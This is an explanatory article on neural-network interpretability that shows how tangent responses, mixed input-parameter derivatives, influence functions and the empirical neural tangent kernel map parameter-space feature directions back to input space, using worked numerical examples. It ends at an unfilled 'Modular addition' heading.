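# Mapping Parameter-Space Feature Directions Back to Input Space with Network Jacobians

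## What is a direction in parameter space, and what would it mean to find it in the input?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, combines it with the parameters through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and produces an output, such as a score for each possible label or next word. Most of the parameters are weights, which multiply the values passing through the network. Training repeatedly makes small changes to all the parameters so that the outputs on known examples improve. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and only the input varies.

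Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Much of their work is a search for features, which are properties of inputs that the network detects or uses, such as a wheel in a photograph or a past-tense verb in a sentence. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, treats a feature as a function that gives each input a number. Researchers have mostly looked for features in activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way from a particular input to its output. Fewer have looked in the parameters, for ways of changing many weights at once that correspond to a single learned feature. Such a change is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in the network, and reading the list doesn't reveal what the change does. To learn that, researchers have to map it back to the inputs, which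 they do with derivatives.

### Networks, gradients and Jacobians

A network can be written as f(x;θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. In practice the weights sit in many separate matrices, but any matrix can be flattened into a single column of numbers by stacking its columns (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*). Joining these columns end to end turns the network into one point in a space with as many dimensions as it has parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, study what they call a small language model, whose θ has about 67 million entries.

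A parameter direction is a vector v with one entry per parameter. Moving the network a small amount ε along v means replacing its parameters θ with θ + εv, which changes each parameter by ε times its entry in v. A parameter with entry 2 moves twice as far as one with entry 1, and a parameter with entry 0 doesn't change. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) describes a parameter direction as many parameters, across neurons and matrices, moving together in fixed proportion.

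The gradient of a network output f, such as the score for "cat", is a vector with one entry per weight, written ∇_θ f. Each entry is the rate at which f changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase in f. Its dot product with v (the sum of the products of matching entries) is the rate at which f changes as the weights move along v.

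Most networks have several outputs, each with its own gradient with respect to the parameters. The parameter Jacobian is the table whose rows are these gradients, so with n outputs and P parameters it has n rows and P columns. Differentiating with respect to the input instead gives the input Jacobian, which has one column for each pixel or other input coordinate. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which applies Jacobians to the theory of conscious experience, says that the input Jacobian captures which aspects of the world a system is sensitive to, while the parameter Jacobian captures how the outputs would shift if the weights did. Mapping a parameter direction into the input requires both kinds of derivative.

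The parameter Jacobian of a large network is too big to write out in full. Lin estimates that for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters it would fill 40,000 gigabytes. But one rarely needs the whole matrix, only its product with a single vector v. *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) explains this Jacobian-vector product as how the output changes if one nudges the variables slightly in the direction v. The software that computes derivatives for training can compute the product without building the Jacobian. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the product is Vx, where V is the direction v in matrix form, so one can compute it by running the same layer with V in place of W.

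### Why look in the parameters at all

Activations show what the network computed on an input, and the parameters, together with the network's nonlinear steps, carry out that computation. Bushnaq and colleagues make roughly this distinction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing new information for later layers.

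Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the distinction matters because activations often do not reveal how a network computes. In one of their examples, a network receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, but none of its computations use this fact. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may mistake a property of the data for something the network learned. In another example, a layer of ten neurons approximates x². Each neuron computes a line with a bend in it, and the outgoing weights add the ten results in one particular combination. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space therefore matters to the rest of the network, and the other nine dimensions are by-products. The outgoing weights give this direction, but nothing in the activations singles it out. Chughtai and Bushnaq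 conclude that weights contain the whole functional structure of a model "because they are the model".

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they form a fairly simple space containing everything the network needs for its prediction. The reply from the post's side agreed that the argument is not conclusive. Another reader pointed out that in the x² case one can recover the right direction by collecting gradients with respect to the activations. That is true, but it mostly supports the post's point, since the information in those gradients comes from the downstream weights.

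An opposing comment is harder to answer. The commenter wrote that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still knows nothing about whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Identical weights might be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. The parameters specify the computation but not what the inputs mean, which is the best reason for wanting to map a parameter direction back to the data.

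Bushnaq and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own project, which is that a network's parameters form a single vector, and a vector has no obvious division into parts. The vector (5, 3) equals (5, 0) + (0, 3), but it also equals (4, 4) + (1, −1), and the arithmetic doesn't determine which pair contains the real parts. Engineers do build networks out of neurons, layers and attention heads (the parallel units that move information between positions in a text), but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite a good deal of evidence that learned mechanisms don't follow those boundaries. For example, a network may implement the knowledge that the sky is blue with neurons scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space holds it. Shifting the parameters along this vector changes the output on inputs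 that call for the fact, while removing the vector entirely makes no difference on any other input.

If that is right, the vector is identified by its effect on different inputs and cannot be identified from the numbers in θ alone. Cao and colleagues make the same observation about a single matrix, whose entries do not determine which of its many decompositions matches the mechanisms the network actually uses. Parameter decomposition methods, which learn such vectors, therefore add requirements, such as that only a few vectors should matter on any one input.

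Directions of this selective kind exist, at least in very small networks. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) studied a toy network that compresses five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. They learned five parameter directions, moved the weights along each in turn, and measured the outputs on 1,000 inputs. Moving along one direction mainly changed the outputs for examples in which the matching feature was active, with a little spillover to features whose encodings overlapped with it. They chose a network whose parts researchers already understood, so the experiment makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how cleanly a large model divides.

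### The tangent response

That experiment moved the weights by a definite amount and watched what happened. Shrink the amount towards zero and one obtains the tangent response, the rate at which the output on input x changes as the parameters start to move along v:

φ_v(x) = ∇_θ f(x;θ)·v

The word "tangent" follows usage like that in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020), which calls the derivatives of a network with respect to its parameters "tangent features". Honarvar uses the same quantity and calls it the "induced effect".

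For example, let f(x) = (w·x)² be a network with a single unit and weights w = (1, 0). For the input x = (3, 1), w·x = 3 and the output is 9. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is 2(w·x)x = 6(3, 1) = (18, 6). The parameter direction v = (0, 1) raises the second weight and leaves the first unchanged. The tangent response is the dot product of the gradient with v, (18, 6)·(0, 1) = 6.

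One can check this without calculus. Moving w along v by ε gives the weights (1, ε), so w·x becomes 3 + ε and the output becomes 9 + 6ε + ε². With ε = 0.1 the output is 9.61, a rise of 6.1 per unit of movement. With ε = 0.01 it is 9.0601, a rise of 6.01 per unit. In general the rise per unit is 6 + ε, which approaches 6 as ε shrinks to zero.

This is useful because v can stay fixed while the input varies. For any input (x₁, x₂), this unit's tangent response is 2x₁x₂, so v defines a feature, meaning a function that assigns a number to each input.

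| Input x | Output f(x) | Tangent response along v |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 9 | −6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The first three inputs produce the same output but have different tangent responses. The tangent response can be zero even when an input has plenty of what v adds weight to. This happens for the input (0, 1) in the last row, where the unit is at the bottom of its curve, so a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the output.

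Doubling v changes the response from 6 to 12, so responses along different directions are comparable only if the directions have the same length. Reversing v changes the response from 6 to −6. The sign is a matter of convention, and Chrisman and colleagues note that their method is as likely to return a vector as its opposite. The units used to store the weights also matter. If the second weight were ten times some stored number, a unit step in the stored number would give a response of 60.

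The response is also local, so it predicts the change in output accurately only for small steps. A step of 10 along v would raise the little unit's output by 160, but the rate of 6 predicts 60. The response also changes with the current weights, and at w = (0, 1) the same v and x give a response of 2. Honarvar measured how much this matters during training by recording the weights of small networks as they learned to fit a sine curve. He extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved, multiplied each direction's response by the distance travelled, and added up the results. When he recomputed the responses along the way, ten directions reproduced the accumulated change in output at epoch 20,000 with an average R² of 0.998 over 15 runs (1 would be a perfect match). The reconstruction got steadily worse if he kept the responses fixed at their values before training. Because a tangent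 response describes a network at only one setting of its weights, interpreting a trained network requires computing the response at the trained weights.

### Three questions about the input

Mapping a direction back to input space can mean at least three things: finding which examples contain the feature, where in a given example it lies, or which change to that example would strengthen or weaken it.

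Finding which examples contain a direction requires a presence score, a single number per example. The tangent response can serve as one. Lin obtains a different score from similarities between the gradients of different examples, and compares it with known properties such as whether a passage contains a certain part of speech. "Contains" has more than one reasonable meaning, and Bushnaq and colleagues use two. A piece of the parameters may count as active because the values arriving at it line up with what it responds to, or because removing it would change the final output. The two can disagree when later parts of the network suppress its effect. In language models, there is usually one such score per position in the text, but this only partly shows where in the input the direction is found. A score that peaks on the colon that opens an emoticon shows where the network uses the component,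 while the words that made an emoticon likely may appear much earlier.

Finding where a feature lies in the input is different from finding what would change it, though the two are often confused. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. The gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels shows what would make the image more or less a car, not what makes it a car. For example, suppose the score is 5x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0, 4). The score is most sensitive to x₁, changing at a rate of 5, but x₁ is zero, so the entire score of 4 comes from x₂.

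Samek and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an image that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Sensitivity analysis marks pixels in the flowers, because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster. These pixels correctly show where a change would raise the "rooster" score, but it would be wrong to read them as showing where the network found the rooster.

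The same split applies to parameter directions, with the tangent response in place of the class score. The gradient of this response with respect to the input, called the input map, shows which small changes to the pixels would raise or lower the response. We need separate evidence to establish whether the brightest pixels in the map are also where the feature lies.

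## How do derivatives carry a parameter direction into the input?

To obtain the input map, one differentiates the output first with respect to the parameters, which gives the tangent response along v, and then with respect to the input:

∇_x φ_v(x) = ∇_x [∇_θ f(x;θ)·v]

The map has one entry per input coordinate, so the map for a photograph is an image of the same size. An entry is positive wherever increasing that pixel's value would raise the response.

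For the earlier single unit f(x) = (w·x)², with weights w = (1, 0) and direction v = (0, 1), the tangent response is 2x₁x₂. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2x₂ and 2x₁, so the input map at (3, 1) is (2, 6). Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 increases the response from 6 to 6.06, while raising x₁ from 3 to 3.01 increases it only to 6.02. The larger entry is on x₂, the coordinate to which v adds weight, as one would hope. The less obvious entry on x₁ comes from differentiating the factor w·x, which equals x₁ here.

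### The mixed derivative

The general version uses a matrix M, the mixed derivative, with one row per input coordinate and one column per parameter. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which ∂f/∂θ_j changes as x_i increases. The input map is the product Mv. For the little unit at (3, 1), M has rows (12, 2) and (0, 6), so multiplying by v = (0, 1) gives the second column, (2, 6).

Caterini and Chang (2016), in *A Novel Representation of Neural Networks*, note that the order of the two differentiations doesn't matter if the function is twice continuously differentiable. The input map is therefore also the rate at which the ordinary input gradient, the quantity behind most saliency maps, changes as the weights start to move along v. In the example, the input gradient of f at (3, 1) is (6, 0), because the unit puts no weight on x₂. Moving the weights to (1, ε) changes the gradient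 to (6 + 2ε, 6ε + 2ε²), whose rate of change at ε = 0 is (2, 6). An ordinary saliency map of this unit would show nothing for x₂, but the input map shows that a small step along v would make the gradient for x₂ nonzero.

*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) used the singular vectors of M (its strongest matched pairs of input and parameter directions) to study which input directions an architecture favours before training. If we already have a parameter direction v, we only need to compute Mv to map it into input space.

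### One layer's weights

The formula becomes much easier to read when v changes a single layer. Let a be the vector of values arriving at the layer, W its weight matrix, and z = Wa its result before any nonlinear step. Let δ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z, so that each entry of δ gives the rise in the output per unit rise in one entry of z. Now write the parameter direction as a matrix V of the same shape as W, and replace W with W + εV. The layer's input a stays the same, since it depends only on earlier layers. The result z moves by εVa, and to first order the output moves by δ·(εVa). The tangent response is therefore

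φ_V(x) = δᵀVa

Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output backwards, leads to the same formula. For a standard layered network, Caterini and Chang derive the gradient with respect to a weight matrix as a column vector times a row vector, δaᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is δ_i a_j. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of V and summing the results gives δᵀVa.

The simplest kind of V is a rank-one matrix, V = urᵀ, which reads along one direction r and writes along one direction u. Its response is

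φ_V(x) = (δ·u)(r·a)

The factor r·a measures how well the layer's input matches r, the direction V reads. The factor δ·u measures how much the output would change if the layer wrote more of u. The tangent response is the product of the two, so it is zero if r is absent from the input or if later layers don't respond to u. The factors correspond roughly to Bushnaq and colleagues' two senses of an active component, one about matching the input and one about downstream effect. It is worth recording them separately, because the product alone doesn't distinguish a strong match with a weak effect from a weak match with a strong effect, and a positive product can come from two negative factors.

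Any other V is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its response is the sum of their responses. Similarly, the response to a direction that spans several layers is the sum of the responses for each layer, because the response is linear in v. Many networks also use the same matrix in several places. A language model, for example, applies the same layer to every position in a text. Each position t then has its own a_t and δ_t, and the total response is the sum of the terms δ_tᵀVa_t. Each term is the presence score for its position, and one has to differentiate it with respect to the input to find which earlier words it depends on.

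### Two ways for a pixel to matter

Both factors of the rank-one response depend on x, so the product rule splits its gradient into two terms:

∇_x φ_V = (δ·u) ∇_x(r·a) + (r·a) ∇_x(δ·u)

The first term comes from how a changes with the input. It marks pixels where a change would make the layer's input match r better, and scales them by the output's current sensitivity to u. The second term comes from how δ changes with the input. It marks pixels where a change would make the output more sensitive to u, and scales them by how well the layer's input already matches r. For a general V, the two terms are (∂a/∂x)ᵀVᵀδ and (∂δ/∂x)ᵀVa.

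Caterini and Chang prove a layer-by-layer version of this split. They wanted to train networks whose outputs stay constant as the input moves in a chosen direction, so they started from an input direction and computed a gradient for the weights. The input map uses the same mixed derivative in reverse, taking a direction in the weights to a vector over the input.

In the one-unit example the layer's input is x itself and δ is 2(w·x), or 2x₁ at the current weights. The two terms separate cleanly:

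| Input x | Tangent response | Term through a | Term through δ | Input map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (0, 6) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| (3, −1) | −6 | (0, 6) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 6) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The 2 on x₁ comes from the slope of the squared unit, not from the inputs that v weights. Raising x₁ makes the unit steeper, so its output changes more in response to whatever v adds.

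The response is zero at both (3, 0) and (0, 1), but the maps are completely different. At (3, 0), the coordinate that v reads is zero, and the map points to x₂. At (0, 1), that coordinate is nonzero, but the unit is at the bottom of its curve, and the map points to x₁ because changing x₁ would make the unit sensitive again. The first term is the main guide to where V's feature is in the input, so it helps to compute the terms separately where possible.

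### What happens in a ReLU network

Many image networks use the ReLU, a nonlinear step that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a small enough change in input doesn't change the slope, except at zero. If the network's output is also linear, such as the raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability, then δ is a product of fixed weights and these ones and zeros. A small change in x then does not change δ, so the second term is zero.

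That leaves (∂a/∂x)ᵀVᵀδ, which is easy to compute. Ordinary backpropagation carries δ down to the layer, multiplies it by Wᵀ, and continues to the input. The input map does the same but uses Vᵀ in place of Wᵀ at that layer. Every other weight stays the same, and every ReLU keeps its on-or-off state, including those directly after the altered layer.

For example, take two ReLU units that read x = (3, 1) with weights (1, 0) and (1, −5). Their pre-activations are 3 and −2, so the first unit is on and the second is off. Let the output be twice the first unit plus the second, which gives δ = (2, 0). Let V add one unit of weight on x₂ to both units. The ordinary input gradient is (2, 0), and the input map along V is (0, 2). The second unit contributes nothing because it is off, even though V changes its weights as much as the first unit's.

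If V is W itself, the map is the ordinary input gradient. If several matrices add up to W, as in many parameter decompositions, their maps add up to that gradient, so they divide a familiar saliency map into one part per component. (If connections bypass the layer, the maps add up only to the part of the gradient that passes through it.) In some networks without biases, the constants that many layers add to their results, multiplying each entry of the map by its input coordinate and summing gives the response. Here the sum is 0×3 + 2×1 = 2, which equals the response. For the squared unit at (3, 1), the sum is 12 but the response is 6, so one can't read the products as shares of the response in every network.

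The input can still affect the response through δ, even where that term of the derivative is zero. Suppose x₁ in the ReLU example rises from 3 to 6. The second unit switches on when x₁ passes 5, δ becomes (2, 1), and the response jumps from 2 to 3. The map at (3, 1) gives x₁ an entry of zero, and it would still do so at x₁ = 4.99. x₁ changes δ only at the kink, where the derivative doesn't exist, so the map misses this effect everywhere else. This makes ReLU maps simpler and easier to interpret as maps of the inputs V acts on, but they leave out real effects that need a larger change in the input.

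Smooth nonlinear steps such as sigmoid and tanh keep the second term because their slope changes continuously with the value entering them, so any pixel that moves this value also moves δ. Attention keeps the term because an attention head averages vectors from different positions in a text, using weights that depend on the text. If V changes the matrix that produces those vectors, then δ at each position includes the attention weight there. A word can therefore receive a large entry in the map even if V doesn't change that word's vector, because changing the word would redirect the head's attention to a position whose vector V does change.

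The second term also returns when one differentiates a loss, which measures the error of an output, and not the output itself. With the squared-error loss L = ½(f − y)², where y is the correct answer, the sensitivity of the loss to the output is f − y, and this changes with x even in a ReLU network. The input map for the loss works out as

(f − y) ∇_x φ_v + φ_v ∇_x f

The second part is a multiple of the ordinary input gradient for any v. In the earlier example of the squared unit at (3, 1), f is 9. If the correct answer is 8, the map for the loss is (2, 6) + 6(6, 0) = (38, 6). Almost all of it now falls on x₁, even though v doesn't change the weight on x₁. Converting a score to a probability causes a similar problem, because the slope of the conversion depends on the score. To locate a single direction, it is usually better to differentiate the raw score.

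### The input change that imitates a weight change

There is another way to connect the two spaces that looks just as natural. A step along v changes the outputs, and so does a small displacement Δx of the input. One could look for the displacement that has the same effect on the outputs as the weight change, by solving

J_x Δx = J_θ v

where J_x is the input Jacobian and J_θ the parameter Jacobian. This seems to translate v directly into pixels. For a network with one output, however, it says nothing new about location.

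With one output, J_x is just the input gradient written as a row, and J_θ v is the single number φ_v(x). Many displacements solve the equation, because one can add any movement that leaves the output unchanged. The usual choice is the shortest:

Δx = φ_v(x) ∇_x f / ‖∇_x f‖²

This is the ordinary input gradient times a number. The direction v affects only that number, so every v with a nonzero response gives the same saliency map, up to scale and sign.

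In the example, ∇_x f at (3, 1) is (6, 0) and the response is 6, so the shortest displacement is (1, 0), whereas the input map is (2, 6). Moving the input to (3 + ε, 1) gives an output of 9 + 6ε + ε², exactly what moving the weights to (1, ε) gives. The displacement lies wholly on x₁, even though v adds weight only to x₂, because the current weights ignore x₂ and moving it would not change the output. A step along the displacement raises the response at a rate of 2 per unit of distance, compared with about 6.3 for a step along the input map.

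With several outputs, the shortest solution is a combination of the outputs' input gradients in proportions set by v, so different directions can give different pictures. Each picture is still a mixture of ordinary saliency maps, and if the outputs' gradients overlap too much, there may be no exact solution. The displacement is well suited to finding an input change that mimics an edit to the weights, but not to finding what the edited weights respond to in the input.

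### Computing the map

As with the parameter Jacobian, the software can compute M's product with v without building M. For a network with 67 million parameters that reads 32-by-32-pixel colour images, M would have more than 200 billion entries for each image.

Two modes of automatic differentiation make this possible. Forward mode computes a Jacobian-vector product by starting with a direction of change and calculating the rate of change of each value along with the value itself. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, starts from one output and computes its gradient with respect to everything before it. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* lists four ways to combine the modes to multiply a vector by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of a function. These methods also work for the input map because M is a block of the larger Hessian taken over the inputs and parameters together.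 One multiplies that Hessian by a vector with v in the parameter slots and zeros in the input slots, then keeps the input part of the result.

The first and most direct combination uses a forward-mode pass to compute φ_v(x), a single number, and then backpropagates from that number to x to get the map. The second, double backpropagation, backpropagates from f to the parameters, takes the dot product of the gradient with v, and backpropagates from the result to the input. The software has to record the first gradient calculation so that it can differentiate through it. The third computes the ordinary input gradient by backpropagation while forward mode tracks how that gradient changes along v. The fourth uses forward mode twice and requires a separate run for each input coordinate, or 3,072 runs for the small colour image.

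For a chain of K layers, each with P inputs and P outputs, each of the first three methods takes on the order of KP² operations and stores on the order of KP numbers, according to the book. Evaluating the network once also takes about KP² operations, so computing a map with one of these methods takes a small multiple of the time for an ordinary prediction. The fourth method takes on the order of KP³ operations but needs very little memory. The book considers forward mode on top of backpropagation the best choice in principle, because it stores slightly less and does fewer additions, but recommends timing the first three methods on the network at hand.

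Memory is often the tighter limit, because backpropagation reuses the intermediate values from the forward pass. Checkpointing stores some of these values and recalculates the rest. For one backward pass through a chain of 64 steps, storing everything takes 64 memory slots and 63 step evaluations. Storing only the first input takes one slot but 2,016 evaluations. Repeatedly halving the chain takes 6 slots and 192 evaluations, which is usually a good compromise.

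One can check the result without second derivatives by computing the input gradient with the weights at θ + εv and at θ − εv, subtracting the second from the first, and dividing by 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the gradients of the squared unit at (3, 1) are (6.2, 0.62) and (5.8, −0.58), which gives (2, 6). In a ReLU network, if this result disagrees with the exact map's and rounding error isn't the cause, the step has probably moved some unit across its kink, and the exact map misses an effect that a modest weight change would reveal. For language models, one takes all these derivatives with respect to the vectors that represent the words, since words can't change by small amounts.

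### Influence functions, an early use of the same derivative

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used the mixed derivative to trace a prediction back to the training data. They estimated how a model's error on a test example would change if they slightly altered one training input and retrained the model, because retraining for every pixel of every image would take far too long.

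Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z with input x, and let θ̂ be the trained parameters, which minimise the average loss over n examples. At a minimum the gradients of all the examples balance to zero. Altering x by a small amount d changes this example's gradient by [∇_θ∇_x L]d, where the bracket is the mixed derivative of the loss with one row per parameter. This upsets the balance by 1/n of that amount. The parameters then shift until the gradients balance again, and the size of the shift depends on H, the Hessian of the average loss:

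Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇_θ∇_x L(z, θ̂)] d

The inverse of H makes the shift large in directions where moving the parameters increases the loss on the other training examples only slightly. The predicted change in the test loss is the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of the test loss.

The formula looks unlike the input map, but a small rearrangement brings them together. Define the parameter direction s = H⁻¹∇_θ L(z_test, θ̂). The effect of each training pixel on the test loss is then

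−(1/n) ∇_x [∇_θ L(z, θ̂)·s]

This is the input map of the training example's loss along s, times a constant. Koh and Liang compute it by first finding s with an iterative method that never builds H, then differentiating the dot product with respect to the input.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children, three of whom returned. To create a fault, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. Inspecting the weights did not expose the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child showed that the four children left in the training data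 were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, and the mixed derivative showed that the "child" feature contributed significantly to their influence. The method therefore identified both the training examples and the input coordinate, although Koh and Liang already knew what to look for.

Logistic regression is also the easiest case, because its loss has a single minimum and H is well behaved. Koh and Liang checked harder cases by removing training examples one at a time and retraining. For a small image network that had 2,616 parameters and hadn't finished training, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

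Koh and Liang also found that influence estimates based on the hinge loss, a standard loss for linear classifiers, greatly overstated the effect of removing examples. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, no matter how near an example lies to it. They kept the trained weights but computed the derivatives with a slightly rounded hinge, which brought the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining to 0.95. Smoothing might also recover some of what input maps miss in ReLU networks, though a result from a linear classifier is weak evidence for that.

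Later tests on deeper networks were less encouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) began with a network small enough to compute H exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, retraining itself gave noisy measurements of actual influence, which may explain some of the disagreement with the estimates.

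*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) develops that possibility further. It confirms that influence estimates match retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for ordinary multilayer networks, then proposes a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the network would change if one adjusted the weight on a single example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to their original values. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) also defend influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Because training is random, the same data can produce different models, so they study how the data affect the distribution of outcomes. In their framework, influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through the training steps, and this result does not assume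 that the loss has a single minimum.

Much of this criticism concerns H⁻¹ and the attempt to predict retraining, and the input map of a given v involves neither. The map is an exact derivative of the current network, so a poor match with retraining is not evidence against it. The criticism does apply if v is itself an estimate of what training on some example would do, as s is. Removing examples also tests a different formula from altering their inputs. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested the formula for altered inputs by partly retraining models on altered data, and found its predictions dependable for small image classifiers and weaker for language models.

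The most careful test in language models so far covers only which training examples matter, not which parts of them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned the subjects of a particular fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence methods could find the sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The methods did worse on reflexives such as "himself", where the best figure was 30% and a simple keyword search scored 100%, and on facts, where they reached no more than 35%.

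The failures on facts followed a pattern. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Two examples can evidently have similar parameter gradients because they share a name, even when they don't share the fact under study. The weakest of the three methods compared was the one that skips the Hessian and measures only how similar the gradients of two examples are.

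## Which examples contain a feature, according to the empirical neural tangent kernel?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is a table of gradient similarities between every pair of examples in a dataset. It yields a set of parameter directions and, for each direction, a presence score for every example.

### From similar gradients to parameter directions

Take a network with one output and N examples, and let J be its parameter Jacobian, with one row ∇_θ f(x_i;θ) per example. The kernel is

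K = JJᵀ

The kernel's entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the gradients of examples i and j. If the entry is large and positive, a small weight change along one example's gradient raises the output on both.

An eigenvector of K is a list u, with one number per example, that satisfies Ku = λu for some number λ, its eigenvalue. So far this is only a way of scoring examples. The singular value decomposition of J connects it to the weights. It writes J as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, in which u has one entry per example, v has one entry per parameter, and σ is a positive number. Every u and v has length 1, the u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. It follows that

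Jv = σu and Jᵀu = σv

Together these give JJᵀu = σ²u, so each u is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue σ². Row i of Jv is ∇_θ f(x_i;θ)·v, the tangent response of example i along the parameter direction v. When σ is nonzero, entry i of u is therefore this response divided by σ.

For the squared unit f(x) = (w·x)² with weights (1, 0), the gradients at (3, 1) and (3, −1) are (18, 6) and (18, −6), so K has diagonal entries of 360 and off-diagonal entries of 288. The eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 648, and its parameter direction is (1, 0), which increases the unit's only nonzero weight. The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 72, and its parameter direction is (0, 1), the v of the earlier examples. Multiplying this second eigenvector by σ = √72 gives the two inputs' responses to v, 6 and −6.

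Lin scores a new input x by combining its similarities to the known examples:

s(x) = Σ_i u_i K(x_i, x)

Each K(x_i, x) is a dot product of gradients, so the sum equals ∇_θ f(x;θ)·Jᵀu, which is σφ_v(x), the tangent response along v scaled by σ. For example, the input (1, 2) has gradient (2, 4). Its similarities to the two known inputs are 60 and 12, so its score is (60 − 12)/√2, or about 33.9. Its tangent response along (0, 1) is 4, and multiplying that by σ = √72 gives the same score.

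The sign of u is arbitrary, as it was for v. If several eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the space they span works just as well, so only that space is meaningful.

With C outputs, there is a dot product for every pair of examples and every pair of outputs. Lin reduces these to a two-dimensional table in two ways. A per-class kernel uses the gradients of a single output and has N rows. A flattened kernel has NC rows, one for each combination of example and output. Either kernel can also be layerwise, meaning it uses only one layer's parameters, so the directions v leave all other layers unchanged.

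### Why an eigenvector might be a feature

The idea comes from a theory of very wide networks. If training barely moves the weights, the kernel stays nearly constant, and a network that minimises squared error ends up computing approximately

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for the training examples and y for their correct answers. Lin acknowledges that realistic networks usually fall outside this regime, including the ones in these experiments. The empirical NTK hypothesis is the conjecture that the formula can still approximate a trained network if one computes K at the trained weights. If so, and if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, Lin argues that their eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, add a condition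 that is easy to overlook: the correct answers also have to line up with the leading eigenvectors.

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, tested the formula on a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition. They added a small penalty to stabilise the inverse. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvin. The formula's was 2.24 with the trained kernel and 21.7 with the kernel from before training. Predicting zero for every material would have given an error of about 17.5, the average transition temperature. A heavier penalty would have reduced the initial kernel's error by pulling the predictions towards zero, so the comparison probably overstates the gap, but the trained kernel clearly contains something that the initial one lacks.

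The trained kernel also placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂. The two compounds share no elements, but in both the electrons behave as if they were extremely heavy, a property that was not among the training labels. This is suggestive, though Kaplan and colleagues picked out the pair after the fact. Good predictions show only that the kernel as a whole preserves what the network learned. Testing whether each eigenvector is a separate feature requires networks whose features researchers already know.

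Lin began with toy networks that compress 50 input features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them. The eigenvalues of the flattened kernel dropped sharply after the 50th, consistent with the number of features. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others. With the adjustment for importance that the theory recommends, the leading eigenvectors matched only the heavily weighted features. They matched nearly all 50 one to one only when Lin weakened the adjustment. A later revision of the paper replaced this experiment with one on a language model.

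### Modular addition

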